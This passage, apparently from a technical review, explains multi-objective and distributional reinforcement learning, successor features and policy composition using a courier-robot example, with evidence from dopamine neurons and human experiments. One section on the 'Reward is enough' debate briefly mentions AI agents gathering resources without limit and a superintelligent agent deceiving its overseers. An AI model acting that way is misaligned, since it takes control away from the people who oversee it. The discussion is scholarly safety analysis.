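Recent work tries to reach more of the front and cover it more evenly. *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces the weighted sum with a weighted Chebyshev score, which judges a policy by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal. If the ideal is five parcels for each office, the one-office routes have a shortfall of 5 and the shared route only 3, so the shared route scores better. The paper bounds how much data the method needs, but only to reach a policy that no small change could improve on every objective at once, and a distant policy might still dominate it.

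*PA2D-MORL* (2026) finds the widest gaps in its current Pareto front and fine-tunes the policies next to them. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) applies Pareto ranking to training agents that use tools. Weighted sums remain common, though. *MOCHA* (2026), which designs robots' bodies and controllers together, learns a vector of values but trains the controller to maximise their weighted sum.

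Whole fronts are difficult to compare. The usual measure is hypervolume, the volume of outcomes that a front dominates, measured from a reference point. *MOCHA* and *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that take weights as input, both use zero as the reference point. With that reference point, the three office routes have a hypervolume of 4, all of it from the shared route, because a route that serves only one office dominates no area.

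A second measure, spacing, is lower when the points on the front are more evenly spread. The method with the best hypervolume can have worse spacing than another, so choosing between methods, like choosing between policies, can involve a trade-off. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an example from a simulated swimming robot, where the method with the largest hypervolume (3.20 million) had a spacing of 88,700, while the method with the best spacing (10,300) had a hypervolume of 2.79 million.

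### The dispute over "Reward is enough"

*Reward is enough* (Silver et al., 2021) proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities can arise from maximising a single reward in a rich environment. For example, a squirrel that minimises hunger needs to recognise nuts, plan where to hide them and remember where they are. AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from wins and losses alone, discovered openings and tactics that earlier programmers had treated as separate problems. The paper argues that a single reward can also cover multiple objectives, since "a scalar reward signal can represent weighted combinations of objectives". It describes multi-objective learning as a special case whose solutions do not usually generalise.

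Vamplew and colleagues reply that this has the relationship backwards. A single reward is a list with one entry, so a method for lists also covers single rewards, but not the reverse. They are formally right, but a scalar can do more than a weighted sum. If the utility is known and applies to individual runs, a scalar reward can work for a robot that remembers its rewards so far, as in the square root example. The remaining cases for vector rewards are goals about averages, such as the vase budget, and goals whose weights nobody knows yet.

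An agent with a vector reward still has to choose one action, as Vamplew and colleagues accept, and dominance will rarely settle the choice. Any consistent ranking of a finite number of options can be written as scores, so when the agent chooses, it uses something very like a scalar. The practical difference is that a scalar agent learns from numbers that already contain the trade-off, whereas a vector agent can apply the trade-off after learning, when somebody can still inspect or change it.

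This is why adaptability seems the strongest of Vamplew and colleagues' arguments. A vector agent can learn about every objective, including those that currently have little weight, and results from envelope Q-learning show that it can then adjust to new weights immediately. Silver and colleagues note that a scalar-reward agent can also learn from other signals, for instance by predicting its observations. The courier might therefore learn to predict broken vases from its camera. But nothing would direct it to single out vases from everything else the camera records, as the designer's list of objectives does.

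The argument from animals is weaker. Vamplew and colleagues point out that an animal's drives work on different timescales, since pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days. One brain region may compare different goods in a common currency, but the exchange rate changes with the animal's needs. They conclude that no single reward could combine these drives. However, a scalar reward can include a changing exchange rate if the state records how hungry the animal is. The evidence suggests that animals keep track of several quantities, which may make learning easier, but it doesn't show that one number couldn't express what they pursue.

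Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for collecting round pebbles and might learn to use tools, persuade people to help and set up a corporation. Vamplew and colleagues criticise this example on safety grounds, comparing it to the thought experiment in which a superintelligent agent told to make paperclips consumes all the world's resources. They propose separate objectives for concerns such as safety, with people regularly reviewing the trade-offs. An agent that meets an unfamiliar trade-off, such as one caused by a parrot loose in an automated factory, could shut down or ask a person.

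Separate objectives make review easier. The courier could explain that route B would have saved two vases in exchange for one parcel. But separate objectives alone don't make the agent safe. In the simulation of toxic work, each worker's dose was a separate objective, and the combined agent still sacrificed one of the workers. The separate totals made the sacrifice easy to see, which supports the case for review, but only for harms that someone thought to list. Vamplew and colleagues also concede that a superintelligent agent might deceive its overseers or be too complex for them to understand.

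Designers who choose a single reward can test their weights before training. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* tried several weights for its search agents' retrieval bonus on 3,840 saved attempts, to see how often the bonus would reverse a ranking based on the answers alone. This helps designers avoid a bad weight, but they still have to retrain the agent if the preferred weight changes.

### Predicting the whole range of returns

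An agent with a single reward can also store more than an average. Let Z(s, a) be the return after action a in state s, treated as a random quantity. The distributional Bellman equation is

Z(s, a) = R(s, a) + γZ(s′, a′)

where the equals sign means that the two sides have the same probability distribution. Taking the average of both sides gives back the ordinary Bellman equation.

Suppose the courier earns 1 on its next step and then reaches a lift. If the lift works, the rest of the trip is worth 10, and if not, it is worth 0. The two outcomes are equally likely, and γ is 0.9. The ordinary update gives 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. The distributional update gives an even chance of 1 or 10, which has the same average but also shows that the trip may go badly. The cautious owner, with the utility √x, would prefer a guaranteed 5.5, which has a utility of 2.35, to this gamble, which has an expected utility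 of 2.08.

Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) turned this equation into a learning algorithm called C51 in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*. The network stores a probability for each of a fixed set of possible returns (*Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, 2020). When a return falls between two of these values, the algorithm splits its probability between them. For example, if the values are 0, 5 and 10, a return of 1 puts 80% of its probability on 0 and 20% on 5, which keeps the average at 1.

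The algorithm still chooses the action with the highest average return, as the update rule in *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows, so the cautious owner gains nothing unless someone changes that rule. Choosing by the average also causes the instability that Bellemare and colleagues found in their theoretical analysis. If two actions have the same average return but different spreads, a tiny change in the estimates can switch the agent from one to the other, and the predicted distribution then changes sharply even though the average barely changes.

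Even so, C51 set a new state of the art on Atari games. It is not obvious why predicting more than the average return should help an agent that chooses actions by the average alone. *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) suggests that distributions may give neural networks a more stable target, and notes that most of the evidence for a benefit comes from deep learning. The benefit may therefore come more from how networks learn than from knowledge of risk.

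A distribution over returns doesn't recover the information lost in the sum. If routes A and B always go as planned, each has a 100% chance of returning 2, so their distributions are identical and still don't show the vases. To represent both the risks and the vases, the agent would need a distribution over lists. Mertens and colleagues expect that agents will need distributions to handle harms on several timescales, but warn that finding a good policy would still be hard.

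Engineers can check a predicted distribution by sending the robot on many trips and comparing how often each return occurs with its predicted probability. The prediction is less useful for an owner with a different attitude to risk, because it describes trips where the robot goes back to maximising the average return after its first action, not trips where it is cautious throughout.

### Evidence from dopamine neurons

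Midbrain neurons that release dopamine fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse. Neuroscientists model this signal as a reward prediction error, r + γv(s′) − v(s), which an agent also uses to update its values. In the standard theory, all these neurons encode the same error, relative to the same average.

Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, proposed that different neurons make different predictions because they weight good and bad surprises differently. Suppose a reward is equally likely to be 0 or 10. A neuron that weights both surprises equally settles on a prediction of 5. If it weights good surprises three times as heavily, it settles where 3(10 − v) = v, which gives 7.5. A neuron with the opposite bias settles on 2.5. Together, these predictions can describe the whole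 distribution of rewards.

They tested this on recordings from individual dopamine neurons in mice. In one task, the mice received one of seven amounts of liquid at random, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. When the reward was 5 microlitres, 13 of 40 cells fired significantly above their baseline and 10 significantly below it. The amount at which a cell switched from a negative to a positive response was fairly consistent between two halves of the data, with a correlation of 0.58.

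In a second task, cues signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of a reward. Of 31 cells, 10 gave significantly optimistic responses to the 50% cue and 9 gave significantly pessimistic ones. Chance would produce about three such cells in total. Dabney and colleagues also found that cells which weighted good surprises more heavily tended to switch at larger rewards, as their theory predicts. This is the most persuasive result, because variety among cells would not be enough to produce it. *Deterministic dynamics of distributional multi-agent reinforcement learning* likewise argues that a code for only the average would not generate such systematic differences.

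Dabney and colleagues recorded most of the cells in separate sessions, which is a weakness because the animals' expectations might have differed between sessions. But they found no link between a cell's optimism and how much the mice licked in anticipation, and they saw both optimistic and pessimistic cells within single animals. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* later reported a similar pattern in the anterior cingulate cortex of primates, where cells' predictions varied and correlated with how the cells weighted good and bad surprises.

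Optimistic and pessimistic cells could all be predicting one quantity, the amount of reward, so these results provide little evidence about separate objectives. Other experiments address that question more directly. Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors*, changed either the number or the flavour of the drops that rats expected. Dopamine neurons fired more after extra drops and also after a change of flavour. *Reward Bases* proposes that animals learn a separate value for each type of reward, such as food and water, and weight these values by current need. Its analysis found that some dopamine neurons responded more to errors about one type of reward than the other, which it describes as preliminary support for the proposal.

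Another proposal, the feature-specific model, keeps a single reward, but each dopamine neuron receives information about only some features of the situation and computes its prediction error from those. Neurons can then respond differently to sights and movements while still responding similarly to the reward. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* found dopamine signals specific to visual features, as the model would predict, but notes that they could instead come from a visual area outside the circuit. If the model is right, varied dopamine signals don't necessarily mean that the brain has several rewards.

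Two papers from 2025 extend the distributional account. The first, *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues, 2025), adds the timing of rewards. With a discount of 0.9 per step, a reward of 10 one step later has the same value as a reward of 9 now, so a discounted average doesn't distinguish them. The algorithm that Sousa (2024) calls time-magnitude reinforcement learning instead learns the probability of each combination of amount and delay. That would let an animal that urgently needs food favour the earlier reward without relearning its values. The evidence comes from only six mice. The paper's supplement lists 43 identified neurons, 29 of them from two of the mice.

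In *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2025) recorded from the striatum, a region that receives dopamine and is thought to store values, in thirsty mice that had learned which cues predicted which distributions of reward. Some neurons encoded the variance of the reward as well as its average. One major class of striatal neurons mainly represented the upper end of the distribution, and the other the lower end. Removing the dopamine input disrupted this code for the distribution but left the code for the average intact, which is stronger evidence for dopamine's role than a correlation between cells. However, the task required no choices, so it can't show whether mice use the variance to make decisions.

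## Successor features

An agent that stores expected totals of parcels and vases can re-rank its routes when the weights change. In 1993, the neuroscientist Peter Dayan proposed a more general version of this idea, in which the agent predicts which states it will visit and then calculates its expected reward from that prediction.

### Predicting future states

Dayan's successor representation is a table with a row for each state the agent might be in and a column for each state it might visit later. The entry M(s, s̃) is the expected discounted number of future visits to s̃ if the agent starts in s and follows a fixed policy.

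Suppose the courier robot starts in the lobby. It goes into the corridor, takes the stairs or the lift with equal probability, and then enters the office, where the trip ends. With γ at 0.9, and counting from the next step, the lobby's row has 1 for the corridor, 0.45 each for the stairs and the lift, and 0.81 for the office. The courier finds the lobby's value by multiplying each entry by the reward for entering that state and adding the results. If the only rewards are 10 for the office and −2 for the stairs, the lobby's value is 8.1 − 0.9 = 7.2. If the office reward later drops to 5, the courier can use the same row to calculate the new value, 4.05 − 0.9 = 3.15, without repeating the trip. As *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* explains, this calculation only rearranges the usual sum of future rewards.

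The table has its own Bellman equation, from which Carvalho and colleagues derive a learning rule. The rule works like the one for stored values, except that after a step from s to s′ the target is γ times the row for s′, plus 1 in the column for s′. The rule doesn't use reward, so the courier can learn the table before anyone has assigned rewards to parcels or vases.

The main drawback of the table is its size. A building with 10,000 distinguishable positions needs 100 million entries, and a robot that sees through a camera may never be in exactly the same state twice.

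### From states to features

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced visits to states with amounts of features. They assume that the reward at each step is a weighted sum,

r = φ · w

where φ (phi) is the list of features at that step, w is the weight vector, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For the courier, φ is (1, 0) when it delivers a parcel, (0, 1) when it breaks a vase and (0, 0) otherwise.

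The successor features ψ (psi) of an action a in state s, under a policy π, are the expected discounted sum of everything in φ that will follow:

ψ(s, a) = E[ φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + … ]

The weights are the same at every step, so they can come outside the sum. This gives the identity on which the method depends:

q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

The value of an action is the dot product of its successor features, ψ, and the reward weights. If there is one feature for each possible transition, ψ is essentially the same as Dayan's table.

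Successor features obey a Bellman equation in which each feature takes the place of reward:

ψ(s, a) = E[ φ₁ + γψ(s′, π(s′)) ]

An agent can therefore learn them with the same methods that it would use to learn values. On route A, where the courier delivers three parcels and breaks a vase after each of the first two, the undiscounted calculation runs backwards from the last delivery through (1, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1), (2, 2) and finally (3, 2). For route B, it ends at (2, 0). The courier can now reprice both routes without moving:

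| Weights (parcel, vase) | Route A | Route B | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.5) | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| (1, −1) | 1 | 2 | B |
| (1, 0) | 3 | 2 | A |

Yang and colleagues' envelope network outputs the same kind of list as successor features, but it predicts the results of acting as well as possible for the weights it receives. Successor features describe a fixed policy, so changing the weights changes the policy's score but not what it does. The agent therefore needs some way to turn old policies into better behaviour.

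### Combining stored policies

Barreto and colleagues' answer is generalised policy improvement. The agent keeps a library of policies, each with its own successor features. In every state, it scores each action under each stored policy, using the current weights, and takes the action with the highest score:

π(s) = the action a that maximises maxᵢ ψᵢ(s, a) · w

For example, suppose the courier comes to a second fork after routes A and B rejoin:

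| Fork | Fast way | Careful way |
|---|---|---|
| First | Route A: 3 parcels, 2 vases | Route B: 2 parcels, 0 vases |
| Second | 4 parcels, 1 vase | 1 parcel, 0 vases |

The library contains a hurried policy, learned with no penalty for breaking vases, and a careful policy, learned when the penalty for each broken vase equalled the reward for four parcels. A new owner sets the weights at (1, −2) for parcels delivered and vases broken. The hurried policy delivers seven parcels and breaks three vases, for a return of 1. The careful policy delivers three parcels and breaks nothing, for a return of 3. At the first fork, the highest score is 4, for taking route B and then following the hurried policy. At the second fork, the fast way scores 2 and the careful way 1. The courier therefore goes carefully along route B and then takes the fast way. It delivers six parcels and breaks one vase, for a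 return of 4, which is higher than that of either stored policy.

In this case the hurried policy's predictions would have been enough, because changing a single action at the first fork was already an improvement. A larger library of policies helps more when an improvement takes several new actions in a row and the first is useless without the rest. If an old policy already takes all of them, the first action's score under that policy includes the benefit of the later ones.

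### Why the combination is never worse

If the predictions are exact, the composed policy does at least as well as every policy in the library, from every state. To see why, let qᵢ(s, a) be the value of action a in state s under policy i, and let qmax(s, a) be the largest of these values across the library.

1. Treat qmax as a first guess at the composed policy's value. Then improve the guess by replacing it with the next reward plus γ times qmax for the composed policy's next action.
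2. The composed policy always picks the action with the highest qmax. The new guess is therefore at least as high as the next reward plus γ times the value of whatever stored policy i would have done next. By the Bellman equation, that sum is exactly qᵢ(s, a).
3. This holds for every i, so the new guess is at least as high as qmax.
4. Repeating the replacement adds one more real step of the composed policy each time, and can never lower the guess. In the limit, the guess becomes the composed policy's true value, which must therefore be at least qmax.

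If each predicted value may be wrong by up to ε, the composed policy could be worse than the best stored policy by as much as 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 40ε when γ is 0.95.

Being no worse than the library is little comfort if all the policies in the library are bad. Barreto and colleagues therefore also bound how far the composed policy can fall short of the best possible policy for the new weights w, when each stored policy is optimal for its own weights wⱼ:

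loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × ( φmax × minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε )

- minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ is the distance from the new weights to the nearest weights in the library.
- φmax is the greatest length that the list of features can have at any single step. Multiplying by it turns a difference in weights into the largest possible difference in reward.
- ε is the largest error in any of the predicted values.
- 2/(1 − γ) allows for these differences to add up over all future steps.

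The bound implies that an agent should do well on a task if it has already solved a similar one, but it is loose. Suppose the penalty for breaking a vase rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and γ is 0.9. The courier never delivers a parcel and breaks a vase in the same step, so φmax is 1. With perfect predictions, the bound allows a loss of up to 20 × 0.1 = 2, which equals the courier's entire return on either route under the old penalty.

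Barreto and colleagues suggest storing a library of policies that covers the range of likely weights, so that every new task has weights close to those of a stored policy. To save memory, the agent could store a new policy only when its weights are far enough from those already in the library. Even so, ten settings for each of four weights would make 10,000 policies, and the agent has to consult all the stored policies at every step. Several agents could share the work of building the library.

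### Collecting objects and reaching targets

Barreto and colleagues tested the method in a simulated space with four rooms. The agent starts in one room and has to reach a goal in the farthest one, for which it always receives a reward of 1. On the way it can pick up 12 objects of three classes. Every 20,000 steps, the experimenters drew a new reward between −1 and 1 for each class, so objects worth collecting in one task might be worth avoiding in the next. Each run went through 250 tasks.

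The experiment compared three agents over 30 runs. The first used Q-learning, a standard method for learning action values, and started afresh with each task. The second chose an old policy for each episode, favouring those that had done well in the current task, and let it select some of the actions. The third used successor features with generalised policy improvement. The second agent's average return was roughly double the first's, and the third's was more than double the second's.

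That agent had an advantage because the experimenters gave it either the exact features or the information it needed to work them out, but a further test shows that this doesn't explain the whole result. Without generalised policy improvement, the agent with successor features did better at first than the agent reusing policies, but the two eventually reached the same level. The successor-feature agent stayed ahead throughout when it used generalised policy improvement, so the library seems to have provided most of the lasting benefit.

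The second experiment used a simulated robot arm with two joints. The agents trained on only four of 12 target positions, for 200,000 steps each. The features measured how close the tip of the arm was to each of the 12 targets, and the weight vector had a 1 for the current target and 0 for the others. Neural networks predicted the successor features of four policies, one for each training target, and every step of experience updated all four, so the agent could learn about one policy while following another.

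The arm soon reached near-optimal performance on each target it practised. While it practised one target, its performance also improved on the others, including eight on which it never trained. This is good evidence that stored predictions can transfer to new rewards. However, the designers had already included the distances to those eight targets in the features, which required knowing in advance which positions might matter. If the features had included only the four training distances, the agent would have had a usable weight vector for a fifth target only if some combination of the four happened to approximate it.

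### Where the features and weights come from

In both experiments, the designers could write down suitable features because they had built the tasks. Barreto and colleagues also tried learning the features in the four rooms. They collected data from a Q-learning agent on the first 20 tasks and trained one neural network to predict the rewards in all of them. The network predicted each task's reward as a weighted sum of the units in a shared middle layer, with separate weights for each task, so those units could serve as features. Most steps had no reward, so they discarded three-quarters of those steps to stop them from dominating the data.

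Agents with learned features reached good performance sooner than the agent with exact features. Barreto and colleagues suggest this is because the learned features were active almost everywhere, which gave the agent something to learn from at nearly every step. The exact features were zero except when the agent touched an object or the goal.

Learned features can only reflect the rewards in their training tasks, though. If none of the courier's first 20 owners cared about vases, nothing in training would make the features distinguish a broken vase from an intact one, and no later choice of weights could add that distinction. The agent also can't freely improve its features, because every stored prediction refers to the old features. Forward-backward representations, developed later, avoid choosing features in advance.

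Weights are easier to learn because, once the features are fixed, finding w is an ordinary regression problem in which the agent adjusts the weights until φ · w matches the rewards it receives. In the four rooms, the agent had a good estimate of the new rewards within 200 steps of a change of task. But a courier that learns only from rewards has to break a vase to learn the penalty for breaking one. If the owner states the penalty, the courier can use it immediately, as the robot arm did with its targets.

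Irrelevant features reduce performance somewhat. When Barreto and colleagues added 15 worthless objects of six new classes, the agent had to predict encounters with all of them, and it performed worse. Random noise in the features also reduced performance. Both declines were gradual, and the two effects roughly added together.

### Checking predictions by counting

An engineer can check successor features against the average counts of parcels and vases over many trips under the stored policy. If the predictions are discounted, the engineer must discount the counts too.

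Comparing each predicted count with its actual value can reveal errors that comparing returns would miss. Suppose the courier predicts (2, 0) for a route that actually produces (3, 2). Both are worth 2 at the original prices, so the error shows up only in the counts.

After every step, the agent can check its prediction ψ(s, a) against the features it has just observed plus γ times its prediction for the next state. Barreto and colleagues train their agents to reduce the square of this difference. The agent can test the weights separately by comparing the reward with φ · w. If the error in the reward suddenly grows while ψ still matches the observed features, the weights have probably changed or the reward depends on something missing from the features. Barreto and colleagues propose watching this error to detect a new task, although in their four-room experiment the agents received a signal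 whenever the task changed.

Generalised policy improvement makes such checks more important, because an agent that always picks the highest score tends to pick overestimates. Barreto and colleagues' four-room agent keeps updating whichever stored prediction determined its latest action, so experience can correct the overestimates that matter most.

The composed policy has to be checked separately, because its guarantee covers total value at the current weights and doesn't limit any one feature. The policy might break more vases than any stored policy does and offset the lost value with parcels. To predict how many vases it will break, the agent has to learn successor features for the composed policy too, which Barreto and colleagues' agent does as it practises the new task.

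### Rewards that are not weighted sums

Successor features give an action's exact value only if the reward is linear in the features. Barreto and colleagues point out that this excludes no reward in principle, since a designer can always include the reward itself as a feature. But the agent would then need a new feature for each new reward, and would have no stored predictions about that feature.

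*Successor Feature Representations* (Reinke and Alameda-Pineda, 2021) studies a case where the reward is not a linear function of the features. The agent collects boxes and triangles, each orange or blue, and there is one feature for each of the four properties. With any weights, an orange box and a blue triangle together earn the same reward as an orange triangle and a blue box, because each pair contains each property once. An owner who wants only orange boxes and blue triangles therefore can't express that with weights. The arithmetic is the same as in the two corridors, where no reward could favour keeping to one side.

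An agent can also predict how often each complete combination of features will occur. It learns ξ(s, a, φ), the expected discounted number of future steps at which the features will be exactly φ. To value an action, it multiplies each of these numbers by the reward R(φ) for that combination and adds the results. The reward can then be any function of the features. Generalised policy improvement still works, with a similar bound on the loss.

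Reinke and Alameda-Pineda compared the two methods on sequences of 300 tasks, giving ordinary successor features the best linear approximation to each reward. When the approximation was good, with an average error of 0.125, the methods performed about equally. When the average error was 1.625, successor features earned less than half as much reward as the other method.

In a second environment, a simulated car earned rewards for being at preferred distances from three markers. The agent with ordinary successor features did worse than Q-learning without transfer, while the new method did best. But the new method also did worse than Q-learning when it had to learn the rewards or the features. Its advantage therefore depends on someone supplying both. Reinke and Alameda-Pineda consider this realistic for robots because robot designers often write the features and rewards by hand.

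Predicting combinations of features takes a lot of computation. If three features can each take 11 values, there are 1,331 combinations, and each extra feature multiplies the number by 11. For the car, Reinke and Alameda-Pineda made separate predictions for each marker, which works only if the reward is a sum of one term per marker. Their method also adds rewards over time. It can treat an orange box differently from an orange triangle, but it can't represent the preferences of an owner who minds the second broken vase more than the first, unless the features record that a vase has already broken.

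### Predictions tied to one policy

Lehnert, Tellex and Littman (2017), in *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the method transfers less than it seems to. In their counterexample, two tasks have the same states and transitions but different rewards for two of the transitions. The best action in the first state is the same in both tasks, but the best action in the second state differs. The successor features of the first state also differ, because they depend on what the agent will do in the second. An agent that learned the best policy for one task therefore has the wrong successor features for the best policy in the other.

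Lehnert and colleagues tested successor features on a ten-by-ten grid, using an agent with a single set of them that it adjusted after each change. When the goal moved to a different corner every 100 episodes, the agent took 34.5 steps per episode on average, compared with 99.5 for a similar agent that learned only values. It had to return to fully random exploration after each change to do this. When 30% of its actions were always random, it learned to reach the first goal but then hit the 200-step limit on the other corners. Lehnert and colleagues attribute the failure to the old successor features, which gave the agent a poor starting point. Insufficient exploration probably also contributed, since an agent that keeps heading for the old corner rarely finds the reward in the new one.

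Lehnert and colleagues conclude that successor features are unsuitable for transfer between optimal policies. This seems fair for an agent with one set of predictions, and it agrees with Barreto and colleagues' finding that the advantage of successor features faded without a library of policies. The conclusion applies less to an agent that has a library, because generalised policy improvement never assumes that an old policy is optimal for the new task. It needs only predictions of what the old policy would do, and these stay accurate when the rewards change. The library still can't supply skills that none of its policies contains, and the agent has to keep learning if the new task is very different.

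### Changed dynamics

Successor features also assume that actions keep having the same effects. If someone locks a door halfway along route A, the courier's weights are still correct, but its prediction of (3, 2) is wrong. As with stored values, the error affects every earlier point on the way, and the courier may have to travel the route several times before the prediction at the fork is right.

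Barreto and colleagues note that an agent with successor features has to relearn only what changed, either the predictions or the weights, but relearning the predictions takes far more work. Psychologists can use this difference to investigate whether people store predictions of this kind.

### Changing rewards or routes for people

The experiments have three stages. People first learn which of several paths leads to the best reward. They then practise only the later parts of the paths, where the experimenters have changed either the rewards or the links between states. Finally, they return to the start and choose a path. Someone who stores only values should make the old choice in both cases, because nothing has updated the value of the first step. Someone who plans with a world model should adapt to both changes, while someone who stores a successor representation should adapt to new rewards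 but not to new links. In an early version of the experiment, people adapted partly to both changes but better to new rewards, which suggested that they combined stored predictions with planning.

In *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026) ran a larger version online with 520 people, half of them heavy drinkers. Participants looked for cash in a virtual apartment or for drinks in a virtual bar. Each environment had ten states and four paths. In the first stage, participants made 24 trips from the start. The first four trips took them along each path once. They then made nine shorter trips from the middle, during which they could discover the change. In the last stage, they chose a path from the start five times without learning the result.

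The experimenters also put new rewards in two kinds of place that previously had no reward. The first was on the way to a known reward, so people had often passed through it, while the second was on a path they had learned to avoid. A successor representation learned from their usual route would contain almost no expected visits to the second kind of place. The learner multiplies the reward there by this near-zero value, so it should ignore even a large new reward.

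| What changed | World model | Successor representation | Stored values | The 520 participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An existing reward | Adapts | Adapts | Does not adapt | Adapted well |
| A new reward on a familiar path | Adapts | Adapts | Does not adapt | Adapted well |
| A new reward on a neglected path | Adapts | Does not adapt | Does not adapt | Adapted well |
| The links between states | Adapts | Does not adapt | Does not adapt | Adapted much less |

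The odds that a participant switched to the new best path were about 25 times higher after a changed reward than after changed links. Among the light drinkers in the apartment, participants switched no more often after changed links than in a control condition where the best path stayed the same. A standard world model, stored values, or any mixture of the two can't explain the difference between the responses to changed rewards and changed links.

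The third row is a problem for the standard successor representation. In Musial and colleagues' simulations, the representation also often failed to find the best path in the first stage, whereas only about 4% to 6% of people failed in any condition. Musial and colleagues suggest that people instead store predictions based on choosing at random at every fork. Those predictions would give each path equal weight, including the neglected one, and people could have formed them during the four compulsory trips.

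A person who has a world model but updates its links more slowly than its rewards would produce much the same pattern. Musial and colleagues prefer their own explanation because it fitted the choices somewhat better. People also chose faster after links changed (about 552 milliseconds) than after rewards changed (about 599), whereas replanning should have slowed them down. But they devised the random-traveller model after seeing the results, and it needs extra assumptions about when people update their predictions. The experiment gives good evidence that people don't replan fully from an up-to-date map, and weaker evidence that they store a successor representation.

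Heavy drinkers showed no more sign of using such predictions than light drinkers did. But both groups adapted less well to changed rewards in the bar than in the apartment, and their choices in the bar were consistent with relying more on stored values.

How people would learn these predictions is also uncertain. Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025), in *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, point out that researchers have usually assumed the step-by-step rule, in which each state's predictions are updated from those of the next state, without testing it against alternatives. One alternative is an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent states that lets one new observation update the predictions for all of them at once. Musial and colleagues think such a trace could explain how their participants learned four paths after taking each one only once. To distinguish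 between the two explanations of their results, they also propose giving people more practice with the changed links before returning them to the start. Slow learners with a world model should improve, while people who rely on stored predictions should keep choosing the old path.

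## Successor features shared by a team of agents

Several couriers working in the same building could share one library of policies and successor features. For a single agent, a composed policy is guaranteed to do at least as well as every stored policy. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?*, find that a team keeps this guarantee if all its agents switch policies together, but not if each agent chooses for itself.

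### What changes in a team

The single-agent guarantee assumes that one decision maker chooses the whole action. In a team, each agent chooses only its own part, and individually sensible choices can combine into a bad joint action. For example, when two couriers meet in a narrow corridor, one should wait while the other goes, but if they decide separately, both may wait.

The guarantee also assumes that actions keep having the same effects. This can fail when a teammate changes its policy, because teammates are part of each agent's environment. For example, one courier may predict three parcels on the assumption that the other takes the stairs and leaves the lift free. If the other switches to a stored policy that uses the lift, the prediction is out of date, even though the building has not changed.

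Zhao and Li give each agent its own features and weights, and the team tries to maximise the sum of the agents' returns. They compare two ways of using the library:

- In independent composition, each agent applies generalised policy improvement to its own actions, using its own weights. Each stored prediction is what the agent can expect if it takes a given action while its teammates follow one stored policy, and everyone follows that policy afterwards.
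- In synchronised composition, the team picks the one stored joint policy with the highest predicted total in the current state, and every agent follows it.

With four stored policies and ten robots, independent composition can pair the policies in about a million ways, while synchronised composition has four options.

### A team that should have kept to its plan

Zhao and Li prove that independent composition is unsafe with an example in which two robots each make two choices. Call the options left and right. Each robot's reward depends on its own choice and the current state, never on the other's current choice. However, the second state depends on whether the robots' first choices matched. With the weights in the example, the rewards are:

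| | Robot 1, left | Robot 1, right | Robot 2, left | Robot 2, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | 33 | 48 | 56 | 94 |
| Second choice, if the first ones matched | 36 | 60 | 119 | 84 |
| Second choice, if they differed | 101 | 27 | 59 | 34 |

The library has two joint policies. The better one sends robot 1 left and robot 2 right, and then both left, for a total of 33 + 94 + 101 + 59 = 287. The other starts the same way but earns 213.

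Under independent composition, robot 1 assumes that robot 2 will go right, as both stored policies specify. It predicts 33 + 101 = 134 for going left and 48 + 36 = 84 for going right. Robot 2 assumes that robot 1 will go left, and predicts 56 + 119 = 175 for left and 94 + 59 = 153 for right. Both robots therefore go left, and because their choices match, robot 1 can no longer get the 101. Its best option is then to go right for 60, while robot 2 goes left for 119.

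| | First choice | Teammate's assumed choice | Teammate's actual choice | Predicted return | Actual return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | Left | Right | Left | 134 | 93 |
| Robot 2 | Left | Left | Left | 175 | 175 |

The team earns 268, 19 less than the better stored policy earns. A central controller applying generalised policy improvement to the same library would choose for both robots at once and earn 321, the maximum possible.

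The result of 268 is better than the weaker policy's 213, although Zhao and Li describe it as worse than every policy in the library. Their description is correct if the weaker policy is deleted, because the robots then make the same choices and do worse than the only policy left.

Zhao and Li blame robot 1's stale prediction, but robot 1's first choice matched the stored plan. Robot 2 departed from the plan because of an accurate prediction, and as a result it gained 22 while robot 1 lost 41. If each robot had scored its options by the predicted total for both, they would have reached 321. The example therefore shows the harm of ignoring effects on teammates as much as the harm of stale predictions. Scoring by the team's total doesn't solve every coordination problem, though, since two couriers in a corridor could still each decide to wait for the other.

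### When separate choices are safe

Zhao and Li prove that independent composition regains the guarantee under two conditions. Selection alignment requires that the agents can reach the best joint actions when each chooses its own best part. The corridor violates this, because "you wait, I go" and "I wait, you go" are equally good but can't be mixed. Value validity requires the stored predictions to remain accurate for the policy that the team follows. The two robots satisfy alignment, since each state has a single best joint action, but violate validity.

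Neither condition is easy to check directly. The first refers to the best actions for the new task, which the team doesn't yet know, and the second to a policy the team hasn't yet tried. Zhao and Li therefore propose substitutes that an engineer can check in advance.

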